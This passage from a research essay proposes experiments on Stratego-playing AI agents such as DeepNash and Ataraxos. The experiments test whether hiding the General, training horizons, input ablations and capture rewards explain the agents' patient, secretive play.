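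If revealing the General lowered the estimate by more than capturing a Captain raised it, the result would support Perolat and colleagues' explanation for why DeepNash left the Captain alone. If revealing the General barely lowered the estimate, another explanation would be more likely. The altered positions would be slightly unnatural, because a piece is normally revealed in a battle and these positions would have no record of one. Playing the games to the end from both the original and altered positions would check the estimates.

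The same set-up could measure how long the benefit of secrecy takes to arrive. The simulator would reveal the General to the opponent after 40 moves in some games, after 100, 200 or 400 moves in others, and not at all in the rest. If 40 moves of secrecy provided most of the total benefit, the delay would be short. If even 200 moves provided little of it, most of the benefit would come later, which would be the best evidence yet that Stratego programs learn to wait for distant gains.

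These games would take little compute. Ataraxos's training averaged about 21,000 moves a second on each graphics processor, including the time spent learning. At that speed, 10,000 full self-play games would take one processor about ten minutes and would be enough to measure an average result to within about 0.01.

Another experiment would follow games after an exchange in which Ataraxos loses a strong piece. It might seem natural to look for an estimated value that falls at the exchange and climbs back later. But an accurate value function already allows for gains that are still to come, so on average its estimate shouldn't climb at all. The delay would show up in the material:

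| What happened | Estimated value | Material afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A gamble failed | Falls at the battle and, on average, stays down | May never recover |
| A sacrifice paid off quickly | Holds steady or rises | Recovers within a few dozen moves |
| A sacrifice paid off late | Holds steady or rises | Stays lower for hundreds of moves |

If the estimates reliably climbed after such losses, that would mean the losses were leading to gains the value function had failed to predict. Researchers could start with the 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, for which Sokota and colleagues have published the network's estimates, but they would need thousands of self-play games to find dependable patterns.

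A further test would remove the recent moves, the permanent records of each piece's behaviour, or both from Ataraxos's input. If it still hid its General without either, that behaviour would depend mainly on the current position. If it stopped hiding the General only when the permanent records were removed, it would be using information from much earlier in the game. Blank inputs might disrupt the play of a network that had never received them, so training new versions without those inputs would be a better test.

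Researchers could also train versions under different draw limits, such as 50, 100, 200 and 400 moves without a battle, and test them all under the same rules. If versions trained under longer limits kept secrets for longer, their patience would reflect the horizon of their training. If all the versions behaved similarly, that would suggest a weaker link. Any battle resets this count, so a cap on the length of the whole game would be a cleaner test. A version trained only on games of up to 400 moves could then play without the cap. If it still gave up immediate advantages for benefits that came more than 400 moves later, that would be modest evidence that training on short tasks doesn't keep a system's behaviour short-sighted.

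The most demanding experiment would make captures part of the reward. A version of Ataraxos could receive 0.02 for each capture, in addition to the usual +1 for a win, so that it would give up some immediate reward by leaving a Captain alone. If it still kept its General hidden and won more often as a result, it would have learned to sacrifice a reward now for a larger one later. If it took the Captain whenever it could, DeepNash's restraint would look more like the result of a reward that gave nothing for captures.
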